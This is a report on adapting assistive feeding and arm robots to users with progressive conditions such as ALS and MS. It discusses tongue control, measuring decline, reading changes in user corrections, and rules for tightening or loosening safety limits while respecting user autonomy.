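Tongue control is an option for people who can't use their hands. Khan, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of a Tongue-Controlled Wrist Abduction-Adduction Assistance*, tested it with five people with spinal cord injuries and one with ALS. The participants wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the user's own arm, and steered it by moving a small metal ball over sensors in the mouth. They completed 13 of 18 drinking trials without spilling when a sideways wrist joint was switched on, compared with 3 of 18 when it was locked. Software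 also kept the cup level when the joint was on, so the improvement doesn't come only from the users' control.

The participant with ALS, a 74-year-old man, rated his acceptance of the system at 9, where 10 was the worst score, and blamed the control interface. One participant with a spinal cord injury did the same, while the other four gave ratings between 1 and 5. Each person had a single two-hour session after two training sessions with the tongue control, so the study can't show how long someone with ALS could keep using it. ALS can weaken the muscles of the mouth and throat, so even a user who likes tongue control may need another input later.

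### Tracking ability

Frequent measurements at home can reveal a trend sooner than occasional clinic visits. *The use of digital outcome measures in clinical trials* cites a study in which daily measurements, including grip strength, tracked ALS more accurately. Some measurements need no separate test. In *The Use of Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics*, typing on a phone explained 42% of the variation in a hand-function test among 98 people with multiple sclerosis. But the link was weaker for changes within one person, which a home robot needs to detect, than for differences between people.

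The arm could record how far the user turns their head and how quickly they answer a "ready" prompt. The system then has to decide how much weight to give old readings. Suppose head rotation falls by 1° a week. An equal average of the last 20 weekly readings is based on data that are 9.5 weeks old on average, so it lags by 9.5°. Another method halves the weight of old readings each week:

new estimate = ½ × old estimate + ½ × latest reading

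Its data are only one week old on average, so it lags by 1°, but errors in single readings affect it more. The table is based on a typical random error of 5° per reading.

| Method | Lag | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 20 readings | 9.5° | 1.1° |
| Old weights shrink by a fifth each week | 4° | 1.7° |
| Old weights halve each week | 1° | 2.9° |
| Straight line fitted to 20 readings | None | 2.2° |

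With the equal average, the system would estimate that a user who can turn only 30° can turn almost 40°. The straight line works best if the decline is steady, but it can be badly wrong after a relapse or during a recovery. Halving the old weights is a reasonable choice when the course of the disease is unpredictable.

The system should test for sudden changes separately. If a reading is more than 10° below the expected value, the system should repeat the measurement the next day. With a random error of 5° and an accurate expected value, one reading this low will occur by chance about once a year, but two in a row will occur less than once in 30 years. After a second low reading, the system should discard the older data and start again from the new level. The household should also tell a clinician, since a sudden loss may need treatment.

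When control gets worse, the cause may be the equipment rather than the user. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, a switch controlled by brain signals became less reliable after nearly four months without retraining, though the user had no new neurological symptoms. So it makes sense to recalibrate the device, or try another one, before concluding that the user has become weaker.

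Small changes in clinical test scores are also hard to interpret. *Treating to target in multiple sclerosis* reports that a common test of hand function can reliably detect changes of about 18–29%, but changes of 15–20% may matter to the patient. People also get better at the test with practice, so they need three or four attempts before a baseline measurement.

### Why fewer corrections can be a bad sign

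If a user corrects the robot less often, the robot may be behaving better, or the user may be less able to correct it. Tiredness can reduce corrections for an evening, but a decline caused by a progressive disease may last. Suppose a user who can flag 90% of the robot's bad approaches flags eight a day at first and four a day three months later. If they can still flag 90%, the robot now makes half as many bad approaches. If they can now flag only 45%, it still makes about nine a day.

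Periodic input checks can help show whether corrections have fallen because the robot has improved or because the user finds it harder to signal. Over a week, the robot could ask the user for 20 signals at ordinary mealtimes, with the fork away from them. If it detects 18, the user can probably still report most problems. If it detects only nine, the fall in corrections is not evidence that the robot's behaviour has improved. The check may still overestimate how many problems the user can report, because answering a prompt is easier than noticing a bad approach and reacting to it.

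| Evidence | If the robot has improved | If the user is less able to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted signals | As fast and reliable as before | Slower or missing |
| Force readings and dropped bites | Fewer problems | No improvement |
| Repeat of the dummy-head tests | Better results | Same results |
| Caregiver's report | Meals need less help | The user moves less or seems more tired |

If the update log shows no changes to the policy, its settings or its memory, the robot is unlikely to have improved by itself. The user may instead have learned to work around its faults, for example by leaning towards a badly placed fork.

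An increase in corrections is ambiguous too. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that people also send more commands when a task feels hard.

Caregivers can notice changes that the robot's sensors miss, but their reports have limits. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* describes a man with a form of ALS who lost the use of his eye tracker about a year after he started using it. His family then read any eye movement as "yes" and no movement as "no", but as his eye movements became harder to see, errors became so frequent that they gave up this method. Under a code like this, a user who is too weak to make a visible movement appears to be answering "no". A feeding arm that gets no signal should therefore hold back the fork and call a caregiver, because the user may be hungry and unable to say so.

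### Tighten at once, loosen after confirmation

The robot should tighten its limits as soon as a new measurement suggests that the user can do less, but wait for confirmation before loosening them when a measurement suggests that the user can do more. If a fork stops 2 cm too early, the user misses a bite, but a fork that goes 2 cm too far could hit their teeth.

A simple version of this rule has a serious flaw. If every low reading tightens the limit and nothing loosens it, the limit ends up at the lowest reading so far. With a random error of 5°, a user whose ability hasn't changed would lose about 9° of permitted head movement in 20 weeks. The first tightening should therefore be temporary:

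1. After a low reading, the robot tightens the limit and tells the user why.
2. It repeats the measurement the next day. If the result is normal, it restores the old limit, which the technician has already tested.
3. If the second reading is also low, the tighter limit stays.
4. To loosen it later, the robot needs three consistent readings on different days and the user's agreement. A limit near the face also needs a technician's approval, and new dummy tests if it goes beyond what the technician has tested.

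The fourth step matters most in multiple sclerosis, because a limit set during a relapse may be too strict a few months later.

A user who becomes weaker may need a looser limit rather than a tighter one. Someone who can no longer lean forward may need the robot to put the fork in their mouth, which increases the risk of injury. The robot should treat this as a loosening, however clear the decline is. A caregiver should feed the user until the technician has finished testing the new method.

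### Movements the user wants to keep

A robot that adapts to weakness may take over movements that the user can still make and wants to keep. This could affect their health as well as their independence. *Dynamic arm study* notes that exercise programmes can help people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy retain arm function. One person in the FEAST interviews said they would no longer feel in control if they pressed a switch and then had to wait for something to happen.

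The danger is greatest when the robot adjusts its own autonomy. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that give more help when a user is slow or sends erratic commands. But a user may be slow because they are determined to do the task themselves.

The best response is to treat safety limits and help differently. The robot can tighten a safety limit without asking, but it should ask before taking over a movement: "That took longer than usual. Shall I bring the fork closer?" The user might decline and lean forward at breakfast, but accept more help at dinner. *It's Complicated* (2026) similarly suggests that people with ALS who use communication aids may want less predicted text early in the day or early in the disease. It also proposes diary studies in which users say whether each automatic change should have happened. A robot could ask the same question after changing how much it helps.

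Adaptation can also support movements that the user wants to practise. *GRACE* (2025) predicts from clinical scores which arm positions a person can reach unaided, so a robot helping with dressing can hold a sleeve where the person has to reach for it but can do so comfortably. *GRACE* tested this in simulation and in a study with a real robot. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* proposes adjusting an interface to encourage chosen movements after a spinal cord injury. Neither shows that practising with a robot would slow the loss of movement in a progressive disease.

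Offering help doesn't fully answer the objection if the user finds it hard to reply. A robot that treats silence as consent will gradually take over from the people who have the most trouble signalling. The robot should instead keep the level of help the user last clearly chose, and ask again when they are rested.
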